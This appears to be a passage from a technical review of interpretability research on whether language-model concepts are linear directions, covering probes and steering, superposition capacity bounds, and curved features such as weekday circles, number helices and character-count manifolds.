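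Comparing single neurons across models is a stricter test, and it is the one needed to assess recursive generalisation. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, which Nanda co-wrote, compares GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights. Only 1–5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the other models, and those usually had a clear meaning. This fits poorly with the idea that every network groups concepts in the same natural way. However, a neuron for "diy" in one model and a neuron for "do it yourself" in another would not count as a match, even if both had grown from "iy". The models were also small and old by current standards. Cammarata's account would lead us to expect a much larger share of matching neurons in models the size of Qwen3-32B, but nobody has yet reported whether this is so.

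## What does it mean for concepts to be linear, and what supports it?

Concepts that don't line up with neurons can still be readable if a person knows the directions they lie along. SAEs and many other tools depend on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that such directions exist. The hypothesis goes back to word vectors in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 papers that used the term in 2025, up from two in 2022. Many of the papers they reviewed assume the hypothesis to justify a method without testing it.

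The term covers at least four claims:

- Each feature has a direction, and the length of the activation's component in that direction gives the feature's strength.
- An activation is the sum of the active features' components.
- A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, can read a feature's strength.
- Adding a feature's direction to the activation changes the model's behaviour as if the feature were stronger.

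### Reading and steering

If activations are sums of directions, then

h = Σ aᵢvᵢ

where h is the activation, vᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ is its strength. A probe w reads a feature by computing w·h, and steering replaces h with h + cv for some constant c.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses a cat feature and a happiness feature to show that reading and steering can require different vectors. Suppose the direction for cats is (1, 0) and the one for happiness is (0.6, 0.8). A text with cats at strength 2 and happiness at strength 1 has the activation (2.6, 0.8). The dot product of this activation with the cat direction is 2.6, which is too high because the two directions overlap. The probe (1, −0.75) gives the correct reading of 2 because it is perpendicular to the happiness direction.

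| Vector added | New activation | Cat reading | Happiness reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.6, 0.8) | 2 | 1 |
| Cat direction, (1, 0) | (3.6, 0.8) | 3 | 1 |
| Cat probe, (1, −0.75) | (3.6, 0.05) | 3.56 | 0.06 |

Adding the cat direction has exactly the intended effect. Adding the probe, which reads cats perfectly, also removes nearly all the happiness.

A probe can also succeed where steering fails. If a model stores a feature in two coordinates but its later layers use only the second, a probe on the first recovers the feature perfectly, while changing that coordinate has no effect on the output. Conversely, adding a vector that the output layer associates with "she" makes "she" more likely, even if activations on ordinary text hardly vary in that direction. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish whether a model forms a linear representation of a feature from whether it uses that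 representation to produce its output, two questions that the literature often conflates.

### Some features or all of them?

*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some features are directions, from a strong version, in which all of them are. Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative. Finding many linear features is poor evidence that there are no nonlinear ones, especially when researchers search with linear tools.

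Neither version implies that a person can understand the features. For example, a direction might represent how many times the model has repeated some internal step, which would make sense only to someone who already understood the procedure. Smith mainly criticised the strong version combined with the assumption that each direction has a single understandable meaning. Together they imply that a long enough list of features would describe the whole model. In a later review, Smith wrote that the post should have called this combined view wrong, and remained sceptical of the strong version alone.

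Smith objects that a longer list of directions can describe a model less well. A model could represent three colours and three shapes with six directions, so that a red square is the sum of "red" and "square". An SAE with enough units might learn nine directions, one for each combination, and miss that the model adds a colour to a shape. Smith also argues that a model may encode knowledge without having a direction for it. A chess program can move its knights correctly using many narrow heuristics, without representing the general rule anywhere.

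A single nonlinear feature would refute the strong version, but the weak version is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can always reply that a nonlinear feature was not one of the features they meant. Lee and colleagues propose that researchers specify the model, the place in the model, the feature, the data and the permitted error before they test anything. For example, "sentiment is linear" could become the claim that a linear probe at layer 6 of GPT-2 classifies a given set of film reviews with at most 5% error. A test can refute such a claim, but confirming it provides little evidence about other features or newer models.

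The word "linear" is also ambiguous. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah writes that the definition in the 2022 work on toy models conflated the idea that features are one-dimensional with the idea that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He considers the second idea more important. It means that features combine by addition and that a feature becomes more intense as its vector gets longer. A feature with several dimensions can meet both conditions. For example, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that models represent the days of the week in a circle. If each day is a ray from the centre, a longer vector can mean a stronger reference to the same day. Such a circle is a counterexample to the claim that features are one-dimensional, but not necessarily to the claim that they behave linearly.

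Olah thinks most interpretability work could adapt to features with several dimensions. But if features didn't add and scale in this way, researchers would have to rethink basic questions, such as how to interpret weights. He also considered a third requirement, that a linear function can approximately recover a feature's intensity, but was unsure how to formulate it or whether it belonged in the definition.

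### Pairs of words and the choice of inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) gave one of the first formal accounts of what it means for a concept to be linear. As Lee and colleagues explain, the 2024 account defines a concept through counterfactual pairs, which differ in that concept and as little else as possible, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" for gender. A concept can be linear in three senses: the differences within its pairs lie along a shared direction, a linear probe can measure it, or adding a vector can change it.

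Park and his co-authors relate these senses by choosing an inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors that determines whether they count as perpendicular. The ordinary rule is a·b, and a more general one is aᵀMb, where the matrix M stretches some directions and shrinks others. They require that concepts be perpendicular if they can vary independently, such as a word's gender and its language. With this choice, the same matrix converts the vector that measures a concept into the one that changes it.

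The cat example shows how. Let

M = [1.36 0.48; 0.48 0.64]

Multiplying M by the cat probe (1, −0.75) gives the cat direction (1, 0), and multiplying it by the happiness probe (0, 1.25) gives the happiness direction (0.6, 0.8). The two probes are perpendicular under the new inner product, although the ordinary angle between them is about 127 degrees.

In LLaMA-2 7B, Park, Choe and Veitch found linear representations of gender, translation, plurality and the country-capital relation, but not of the part-whole relation. They also reported that independent concepts were close to perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues later objected that almost any vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular. Rescaling the space with a matrix like M can make random vectors nearly perpendicular even when the concepts are not independent. Near-perpendicular concepts are therefore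 weak evidence that the inner product reflects meaning. The successful interventions are better evidence, because a random vector is unlikely to change a word's gender without changing its language.

The definition also requires each concept to have an opposite, or counterfactual. Gender in word pairs meets this requirement, but it is hard to say what the counterfactual of the Golden Gate Bridge would be.

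### When do two representations count as the same?

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which changes to a representation they treat as only changes of description. Most researchers would say that rotating the residual stream, and adjusting the surrounding weights to undo the rotation, leaves the representation the same, but they may disagree about stretching one coordinate.

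Attention heads permit such stretching. A head uses queries and keys only through their dot products, so doubling the first coordinate of every key and halving the first coordinate of every query changes none of the model's outputs. A steering vector for the keys that was (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), while a probe that was (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1) to give the same readings. The cosine similarity between the two vectors falls from 1 to 0.8. Cosine similarities between keys therefore depend on the choice of weights, even among weights that compute the same function. This rescaling leaves the residual stream unchanged, so the argument does not rule out measuring angles there.

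Yao and colleagues classify common measurements by which transformations leave them unchanged. Stretching a coordinate can change angles and lengths, but not the number of dimensions a feature occupies. Rotation preserves both angles and lengths, while uniform rescaling preserves angles but changes lengths. Claiming that two features are perpendicular therefore requires more assumptions about the space than claiming that a probe can read them.

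A single study can switch between these assumptions. Arditi and colleagues (2024) computed a vector for refusal as the difference between two average activations. They tested it by adding it to activations, where its length matters, and by removing the activations' component along it, which depends only on its direction. Both interventions worked, and the researchers concluded that a single direction mediates refusal. Yao and colleagues accept both results but argue that the interventions test different claims about the vector.

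Yao and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to generalise from the geometry of a model's weights must show that it recurs across training runs, which few studies do. They accept the reasonable objection that training produces one set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about the model people use.

### How many features can a linear code hold?

Garg and colleagues found that the number of dimensions sufficient to store and read m features in superposition, when at most k are active at once, depends on how the model reads the features.

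If any method of reading is allowed, an older result from compressed sensing applies. The number of dimensions d needs to be only about

k · log(m/k)

because a nonlinear algorithm can search for the sparse combination of features that explains the activation. If each feature needs a linear probe that is accurate to within a fixed error ε, the theorem gives these bounds:

- about k² · log m dimensions are enough;
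- at least about (k²/log k) · log(m/k) are necessary.

The square comes from interference. If each feature's direction also serves as its probe, the reading for feature i is

aᵢ + Σ aⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ)

where the sum covers the other active features. With strengths of at most 1, every overlap must be below ε/k to guarantee that the total error stays below ε. Overlaps between random directions shrink in proportion to 1/√d, so making them k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions.

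For a billion features, the formulas give the following values:

| Features active at once | Enough for nonlinear reading | Necessary for linear reading | Enough for linear reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 184 | 800 | 2,070 |
| 100 | 1,610 | 35,000 | 207,000 |

These figures leave out constant factors, so only the growth within each column is meaningful. Ten times as many active features require about nine times as many dimensions for nonlinear reading, but between 44 and 100 times as many for linear reading. The total number of features matters much less, because going from a million features to a trillion only doubles log m.

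The theorem supports the idea that a linear code can hold a very large number of features, but the number of dimensions needed rises steeply when many features are active together. A model may need fewer dimensions than the theorem requires, because the theorem covers the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. Random interference partly cancels, and its typical size is only √(k/d). A ReLU and a bias removed small false readings in the pentagon network, but they don't improve the worst-case growth rate.

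Garg and colleagues also prove that a linear code can work even when the features' directions are very similar to one another and each probe is nearly perpendicular to its own feature's direction. For example, each feature's direction and its probe can start as the same unit vector, with the vectors for different features nearly perpendicular. One vector of length 3 is then added to every direction, and a different vector of length 3, perpendicular to the rest, is added to every probe. The directions then have a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with one another, and each probe has a similarity of only 0.1 with its own feature's direction. The readings hardly change, because the added vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the original vectors. Accurate readings depend on each probe being nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' directions.

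This also means that an SAE's encoder and decoder weights for a feature can differ without either being wrong. The proof shows that the strange arrangement is possible, but not that training produces it, and the arrangement disappears if the vectors have to be short.

### Why would training favour directions?

Networks may represent features linearly because the next layer can use them more easily. A neuron starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this lets it pick out a linear feature in a single step, while a feature stored in a more complicated way would need extra computation first. Training may therefore favor linear features, but only for information that later layers need in that form.

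Jiang and colleagues (2024) instead derive linearity from the softmax objective and gradient descent. A language model gives each possible next word y a score h·u_y, where h is the final activation and u_y is the word's output vector. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which means that

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h·(u_queen − u_king)

Training pushes this quantity towards the log-odds in the text. Suppose that learning that a ruler is female multiplies the odds of "queen" against "king" by 7.4, and the odds of "duchess" against "duke" by the same factor. The dot product of the change in h with the difference between the two word vectors must then be about 2 for each pair, since the natural log of 7.4 is about 2. A single shift in h for "female" can meet both requirements.

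Different vectors can give the same products, so the odds don't force the model to use one shared direction. But among the solutions that fit the data, gradient descent tends towards ones in which the differences for a concept point in the same direction. The proof assumes that hidden binary variables generate the text, which is a strong simplification.

Lee and colleagues point out that the proofs by Park's and Jiang's teams apply only to the last layer, where the output scores are linear by design, while experiments usually find the clearest linear features in the middle layers. In one study of six concepts, including refusal and truthfulness, probes and steering worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Many of the known nonlinear features come from the last layer. The convenience argument also applies to middle layers, but nobody has explained why they should be more linear than the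 last layer.

### Mine and yours on the Othello board

An instructive test of the hypothesis used the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs and turn over their opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the state of the board. Nonlinear probes could recover the position of the discs from its activations, but linear probes did badly, which suggested that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

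Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) report that linear probes were right only 62–75% of the time when classifying discs as black or white, but reached 99% at the fourth layer when classifying them as "my disc" or "your disc" from the point of view of the player about to move.

The new description suits the task better. A legal move has to trap the opponent's discs, whichever colour they are, so a model that thinks in terms of "mine" and "yours" can use the same rules on every turn. Colour then depends on two things at once:

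| Disc | Player to move | Mine (+1) or yours (−1) | Black (+1) or white (−1) to move | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| White | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| White | White | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The product of the two columns gives the disc's colour, but no weighted sum of them can. Let s be the ownership, t the turn and ps + qt + r the linear probe's output. The outputs for the two black discs add up to 2r, and so do the outputs for the two white discs. To separate the colours, the probe would need the sum to be positive for black and negative for white, which is impossible because the sums are equal. A nonlinear probe can learn to multiply the two values, so its success did not show that the model's own features were nonlinear.

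Nanda and his co-authors also changed the model's predicted moves with simple vector arithmetic, which is evidence that the model used the features they had found. The case gave researchers a good reason to look again when a linear probe fails, but if they may keep redefining the concept until a probe succeeds, no failure counts against the linearity hypothesis. Here the redefinition followed from the rules of the game and passed a separate causal test. A redefinition that did neither would be much weaker evidence for linearity.

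The result also concerns only how the model stores the board. The model may compute these directions in a messy way, using the local rules that Kumar and colleagues cite.

### How strong is the wider evidence?

Researchers have found linear representations of many other concepts. Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books from LLaMA-2 and Pythia models. The probes improved with depth until about halfway through the network. These results show that the information is present in linear form, but not that the models use it.

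Interventions come closer to showing that a model uses a direction. Turner and colleagues shifted generated text from negative to positive sentiment by adding the difference between the activations on contrasting prompts. Li, Patel and colleagues used probes to choose attention heads, then added vectors to those heads' outputs to make a model's answers more truthful. They scaled each vector by how much activations normally vary in its direction, which makes the change less likely to push activations far outside their usual range. Templeton and colleagues steered the text of a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, towards the Golden Gate Bridge by strengthening one SAE unit.

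Many such studies estimate a direction by subtracting one average activation from another. If the two groups of text differ only in the concept, the result is the steering direction, not the probe. But if texts about cats are also happier by 0.5 on average, the difference in the earlier example is (1.3, 0.4) instead of (1, 0), and adding it makes the text happier as well. A successful intervention therefore shows that a direction affects the behaviour, but researchers must also check what else the intervention changes.

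The larger weakness is how researchers choose their concepts. Sentiment, truth and location are familiar, easy to label and likely to matter in a lot of text. Early work on word vectors shows that such a selection can mislead. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, solved 75% of the analogies in its original tests but fewer than 30% in a larger collection with more kinds of relation. Language models can also give correct answers about a relation, such as the one between companies and their chief executives, without representing it linearly. To estimate what share of concepts is linear, researchers would have to draw concepts at random from a broad list, include rare ones, and choose the tests for reading and steering in advance.

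## Which concepts are not single directions, and what follows for sparse designs?

Some concepts do not fit along a single direction. A line can represent how strong praise is, but the days of the week repeat in a cycle. Language models seem to store several such concepts as curves, and a sparse model may split a curve into many small pieces that are each easy to label.

### The days of the week

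A concept that takes up several dimensions may still be made of one-dimensional features. Latitude and longitude together take up two dimensions, but if they vary independently, a model can give each its own direction. A model can also give each dog breed its own direction if only one breed is present at a time. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation splits it into parts that are independent or never active together.

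To find such features in GPT-2, they sorted an SAE's directions into 1,000 groups of similar ones and rebuilt the activations from each group alone. The days of the week, the months of the year, and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle, in the right order.

A circle makes calendar arithmetic simple. The seven days are 51.4 degrees apart, so adding three days is a rotation by 154.3 degrees:

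| Day | Angle | Position | Day after the rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | (1, 0) | Thursday |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | (0.62, 0.78) | Friday |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | (−0.22, 0.97) | Saturday |
| Thursday | 154.3° | (−0.90, 0.43) | Sunday |
| Friday | 205.7° | (−0.90, −0.43) | Monday |
| Saturday | 257.1° | (−0.22, −0.97) | Tuesday |
| Sunday | 308.6° | (0.62, −0.78) | Wednesday |

The rotation multiplies each position by the matrix

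[−0.90 −0.43; 0.43 −0.90]

For Saturday this gives (0.62, 0.78), which is Tuesday. If the days were numbered 0 to 6 along a line, Saturday plus three would be 8, and the model would need an extra step to subtract 7.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Of the 49 combinations of a day and a duration, Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. The researchers trained a linear probe to find each day's position on the circle, then moved the activation to another day's position and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as inserting the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. The plane containing the circle therefore carries nearly all the information about the day that the models use for this task. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only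 8 of the 49 right, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

When the researchers moved the activation to other points in the plane, Mistral's answer depended on the angle. Mistral's representation of "very late on Monday" also fell on the side of Monday nearest Tuesday. That is weaker evidence for a continuous circle, because adding a little of a separate Tuesday direction to a Monday direction would produce the same shift. None of these experiments shows that the models calculate by rotating the circle.

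### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked more closely at the calculation. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and modelled the activation for a number a as

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

with a cosine and a sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C, which the researchers fitted, places these nine values in activation space. The result is a line combined with four circles.

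A model could add 27 and 35 by adding their angles on each circle. On the circle with period 10, seven tenths of a turn plus five tenths makes one full turn and two tenths, so the last digit is 2. On the circle with period 100, the sum is 62 hundredths of a turn. There, 62 and 63 are only 3.6 degrees apart, but they are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10 and on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. The line separates 62 from 162, which share a position on every circle.

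The researchers tested the helix by patching. They gave GPT-J a problem with a different first number, inserted an activation for the original number, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. The inserted activation was either the real one or an approximation:

| Task | Real activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
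| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

Principal components are the directions in which the activations vary most, so they are a hard baseline to beat. The helix beats them on addition and subtraction, while a helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order does not have this effect. But the unshuffled helix does worse than principal components on three of the other tasks, so the models probably store something else about numbers as well.

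In GPT-J, the activation at the end of the problem comes to resemble helix(a + b). Layers 14 to 18 seem to build it, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the model combines the two numbers. They suggest that it uses identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

Adding a fixed three days is linear, but here both numbers vary, so the calculation needs products. A bilinear layer, which multiplies weighted sums, could compute these products exactly, and a person might recognise the calculation in the weights. An ordinary MLP has to approximate the products with many neurons, which may be why the step is hard to find.

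### A curved count of characters

Much text has a fixed line width, so a model has to predict when the next word won't fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits in the space left.

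A linear probe accounted for 98.5% of the variance in the character count (R² = 0.985). When the team averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. Such a curve is called a feature manifold. A linear probe can still read the count from it because a weighted sum of the six coordinates rises fairly steadily along the curve. The probe's success therefore didn't show that the count lies along a line, just as the failure of a linear probe in the Othello case didn't show that the feature was nonlinear.

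Interventions support the curve's role in predicting line breaks. Removing the six dimensions harmed these predictions much more than others. Replacing the average activation for one count with the average for another changed where the model broke the line, even when the researchers changed only those six dimensions.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the curve. On a line, 150 distinguishable counts would need vectors of very different lengths, and the model's normalisation removes much of the information in a vector's length. A curve can keep the lengths similar and separate the counts by angle. A curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. If both were single numbers, an attention head's dot product would keep rising with the count, with no peak where the line is nearly full. The researchers found heads that rotate one curve relative to the other, so that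 the dot product is largest when the count is slightly below the width. Distinguishing 5 remaining characters from 17 takes several such heads with different offsets.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar curves in open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families. The evidence is correlational, and the plotted shape can be misleading. The principal components of almost any smoothly changing sequence look like waves, so a plot of them can suggest a circle or helix where the model has a simpler curve. In three of the models, the curve made one turn in about 155 steps, close to the 150-character line length that T-Tech chose.

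### Tokens stored at different sizes

The days, numbers and character counts all lie within a few dimensions that a linear probe can find. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) describe a more serious exception in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols. These networks read one token at a time, updating a single vector as they go.

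The smallest networks stored each symbol at a different size depending on its position. Decimal numbers work in a similar way. The digits 3, 7 and 2 can share one number,

0.372 = 3 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.001

and adding (4 − 7) × 0.01 changes the middle digit to 4. But no weighted sum can read the middle digit, because it runs from 0 to 9 ten times as the number rises from 0 to 1. A reader has to remove the first digit before looking at the second, which is why the researchers call these "onion representations".

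They tested three descriptions of the networks by using each one to replace symbols in the stored sequence and checking whether the network then produced the new sequence:

| Size of the vector | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair of neighbours | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
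| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The linear descriptions fail completely in the two smallest networks. The search for subspaces succeeded in a control network of similar size, so the method can work at that scale. In the largest networks, the linear and onion descriptions both work, so a successful intervention doesn't prove that its description is the only correct one. The result is also weak evidence about language models, because these networks are tiny, are not transformers, and use linear subspaces when they are large enough.

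### Does a wider definition of linearity remain testable?

All these cases contradict the claim that every feature is a single direction. Chris Olah's broader version of the claim requires only that features combine by addition and that a longer vector means a stronger feature.

| Case | What determines the value | Does it fit Olah's version? |
|---|---|---|
| Days and months | Angle in a plane | Apparently |
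| Numbers in addition | Position on a helix | Apparently, though the line also uses distance |
| Character count | Position on a curve in six dimensions | Apparently |
| Onion | Size of each symbol's vector | No, because changing the size changes the position |

The onion only partly fits Olah's version. The network adds up its symbols' vectors, but their size encodes each symbol's position in the sequence rather than how strongly it is present. The line in the helix is also hard to fit to Olah's version, because moving further along it means a larger number rather than a more definite one.

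Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Yao and colleagues also treat multidimensional features as compatible with linearity. But stretching the space can turn a circle into an ellipse, so saying that the days of the week form a circle assumes more than saying that they lie in a plane.

The wider version would be nearly impossible to refute without a limit on the number of dimensions, because any 150 average activations fit into 150 dimensions, whatever shape they form. To make it testable, researchers would have to fix the number of dimensions in advance and test addition and scaling separately. For the weekdays, they could check whether changing Monday to Thursday moves the activation by the same vector in a sentence about work as in one about holidays, and whether doubling the weekday component leaves the day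 unchanged. The onion shows that a network can fail such a test.

The choice of what a probe predicts also matters. Lee and colleagues' definition allows a probe to output several numbers, so a probe that finds each day's position on the circle would count as evidence of linearity. Seven yes-or-no probes, one for each day, would also count. The dot product with Thursday's position, for example, is 1 for Thursday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a simple threshold separates Thursday from the rest. All seven probes would succeed without revealing that the days form a circle.

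### From circles to a general theory

Modell and colleagues (2025) offer a more general theory of curved features. As Gurnee and colleagues describe it, the theory proposes that cosine similarity between activations reflects how close two values are within the feature, so the activations for two neighbouring shades of a colour should point in similar directions. Modell's team found curves for colours, dates and years with ripples like those in the character count. If the theory is right, researchers could learn the shape of an unfamiliar feature from these similarities alone, though they would still have to work out what varies along it.

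In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel and colleagues (2025) study the image model DINOv2 and propose that activations are sums of mixtures. The activation for an image patch might combine a point among the animals, near "rabbit", with a point among the colours, near "brown". They call this the Minkowski representation hypothesis, after the Minkowski sum, which adds every point of one region to every point of another. Attention gives a reason to expect this structure, because each head's output is a weighted average of value vectors and so stays within the region those vectors enclose. The layer then adds the outputs of several heads together.

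On this account, a concept is a place in a bounded region. Moving an activation towards "rabbit" makes it more rabbit-like only until it reaches the region's edge, whereas a direction has no natural end. This could help explain why strong steering often produces poor text, but a simpler possible explanation is that any large change takes activations outside their usual range. The argument from attention also doesn't cover the MLP layers, which have no such limit.

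### When steering with one vector fails

Steering vectors don't work consistently, and curved features may be one reason. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested them in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each vector was the average difference between activations for answers that showed a behaviour and for answers that didn't. Adding the vectors worked well for some behaviours and badly for others.

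Steering tended to be more reliable for behaviours whose individual activation differences pointed in similar directions, and whose two groups of activations were well separated along the vector. Braun also found that different types of prompt produced vectors that pointed in distinct directions for the same behaviour but performed about equally well, which is hard to explain if each behaviour has exactly one correct direction.

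Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when one direction approximates the behaviour poorly, and suggests that many behaviours are nonlinear. The measurements are consistent with this, but noisy activations or a set of questions that mixes several behaviours could also explain them.

A failed steering vector also doesn't show that a feature is nonlinear in Olah's sense. A vector for "three days later" would have to change the position by (−1.90, 0.43) to get from Monday to Thursday, but by (1.90, 0.43) to get from Friday to Monday. The average change over all seven days is exactly zero, so a steering vector built from that average does nothing. Yet a single rotation, which is a linear operation, moves every day to the correct one. Steering along a straight line from Monday to Thursday works better than the average, but halfway there the activation is only 22% as far from the centre as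 a real day, so the day is barely represented. For curved features, a better method would move the activation along the curve.

### What a sparse autoencoder does with a curve

An SAE describes activations as sums of directions. Two directions at right angles, with their opposites, can describe every point on a circle, but most points need two active units. Since an SAE has to keep the number of active units low, it may instead learn many directions around the circle and approximate each point with the nearest one. Engels and colleagues relied on this when they looked for circles in groups of similar SAE directions.

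With n evenly spaced directions, the nearest one is at most 180/n degrees away, so the largest error, as a share of the circle's radius, is

sin(180°/n)

The error is 0.43 with 7 units, 0.22 with 14 and 0.11 with 28. Adding more units always reduces it, even though the circle contains nothing new to discover.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) modelled how this affects larger SAEs and found that, under some conditions, an SAE uses so many units on manifolds that it learns far fewer features than it has units. A rough calculation suggests that a simple circle is not the main danger. If n units cover the circle and one is active at a time, the average squared error is about 3.3/n², so an extra unit reduces it by about 6.6/n³. Suppose the circle is active on 10% of tokens and already has 100 units. Another unit would then reduce the error about as much as a unit for a new concept of equal strength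 that occurs once in 1.5 million tokens. At 200 units, the equivalent concept would occur only once in 12 million. An SAE with millions of units could therefore use a few hundred on the circle and still have most of them left for other concepts. A feature that varies in ten ways at once would need vastly more units to cover it finely.

Gurnee and colleagues found this tiling in the character count using a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE whose units can describe several layers together. Ten of its units covered the 150 counts, usually with two active at a time, and together they reproduced the curve closely. One fired at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65, and the ranges widened as the count rose. Crosscoders of different sizes learned very similar ranges, which is evidence against endless subdivision in this case. Noise may explain this. Probes for the count had a typical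 error of five characters, so much narrower units would add little. Some units did split, but by the width of the line instead of the count.

The researchers saw dozens of those units that were vaguely about line breaks and could not tell them apart from examples alone. Their roles became clear only on artificial text with a controlled line width. T-Tech reports a similar problem in open models. The peaks of the 20 most position-sensitive SAE units covered almost the whole range of positions, but the automatic descriptions often didn't mention position. Gurnee and colleagues call the burden of describing a simple curve through many separate units a "complexity tax".

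An SAE also leaves part of every activation unexplained. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Engels, Smith and Tegmark predicted about half of this error vector with a linear function of the original activation. They found that larger SAEs mostly had trouble reconstructing the same texts as smaller ones. The unpredicted part of the error seemed to contain fewer unlearned features than the predicted part. It isn't a measure of nonlinear features, because mistakes by the SAE's encoder can make the error large even when the features are linear. A curved feature, meanwhile, adds almost nothing to the error if the SAE's latents tile it well.

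### Would a sparse model find the circle?

A transformer with few active neurons could tile a curve in the same way. Suppose the residual stream holds the weekday circle. A neuron whose input weights match Thursday's position, with a bias of −0.63, has an activation of 0.37 on Thursday and zero on every other day. Seven such neurons, one for each day, would be easy to label. If each one wrote the position of the day three days later, the layer would add three days correctly, but through seven separate rules. Someone reading the neurons would see "Thursday leads to Sunday" and six similar facts, and could easily miss the rotation. A complete table for durations from one to seven days would need 49 rules.

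A high automated interpretability score, like that of Korznikov and colleagues' Sparse Transformer, can't show whether groups of neurons form a larger pattern.

Weight sparsity creates a different balance. A neuron needs two nonzero weights to read a day from a circle in two residual channels, but only one if each day has its own channel. Separate channels therefore save weights, while the circle saves channels. Which one training prefers would depend on the model's width, its limit on nonzero weights and how often it has to calculate with days. (In the bracket circuit of Gao and colleagues, a single channel represents nesting depth by its magnitude, but a line is a natural shape for depth.)

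If a model trained with sparse neurons from the start has seven weekday neurons, those neurons may be how it computes with weekdays. An SAE is trained on a dense model that already exists, so it can misdescribe that model by splitting a circle into pieces. For a sparse model, it is more useful to ask whether the neurons still work together as a circle or have become a lookup table with a separate entry for each day.

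Researchers could test whether a model adds days by rotating a circle or by using a lookup table if they left some combinations out of the training text, such as every sentence in which someone adds three days to Saturday. A model that rotates a circle should still answer "Tuesday", while a lookup table would have no entry for it. Researchers could also check whether the neurons' output vectors form a ring in the right order, and whether an activation halfway between two days produces a sensible answer. Comparing dense and sparse models with the same loss would show whether sparsity changes the method or only how neurons divide it up.

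Designers could also treat a group of neurons, rather than a single neuron, as the unit of meaning. A layer might limit the number of active groups, each with two or more dimensions, so that a whole circle counts as one active feature. That would remove the incentive to tile the circle with narrow units, but people would have to interpret a shape instead of a label, and the designer would have to choose the size of the groups. Alternatively, designers could keep narrow units and look for families among them afterwards, as Engels and colleagues did with SAE directions.

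### What could "mostly linear" mean?

Even if researchers agreed on every case so far, they could give very different answers about how much of a model is linear, for example when 99 of its features are single directions and one is a circle representing the days of the week.

If 99 of 100 features are single directions and the other is a circle representing the days of the week, the share of single directions is 99%. But an SAE might replace the circle with seven units, one for each day, which would make the count 106 out of 106. An SAE can find only directions, so counting its units always gives 100%. The character count poses the same problem, since Gurnee and colleagues describe it as ten sparse features, one curve or 150 probes.

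The share of variance that is linear in the narrow sense depends on how strong the circle is and how often it is active. If the circle accounts for 20% of the variance in activations, the other 80% is linear in this sense. However, variance is a poor guide to importance, because a component with little variance can determine the model's answer to a question.

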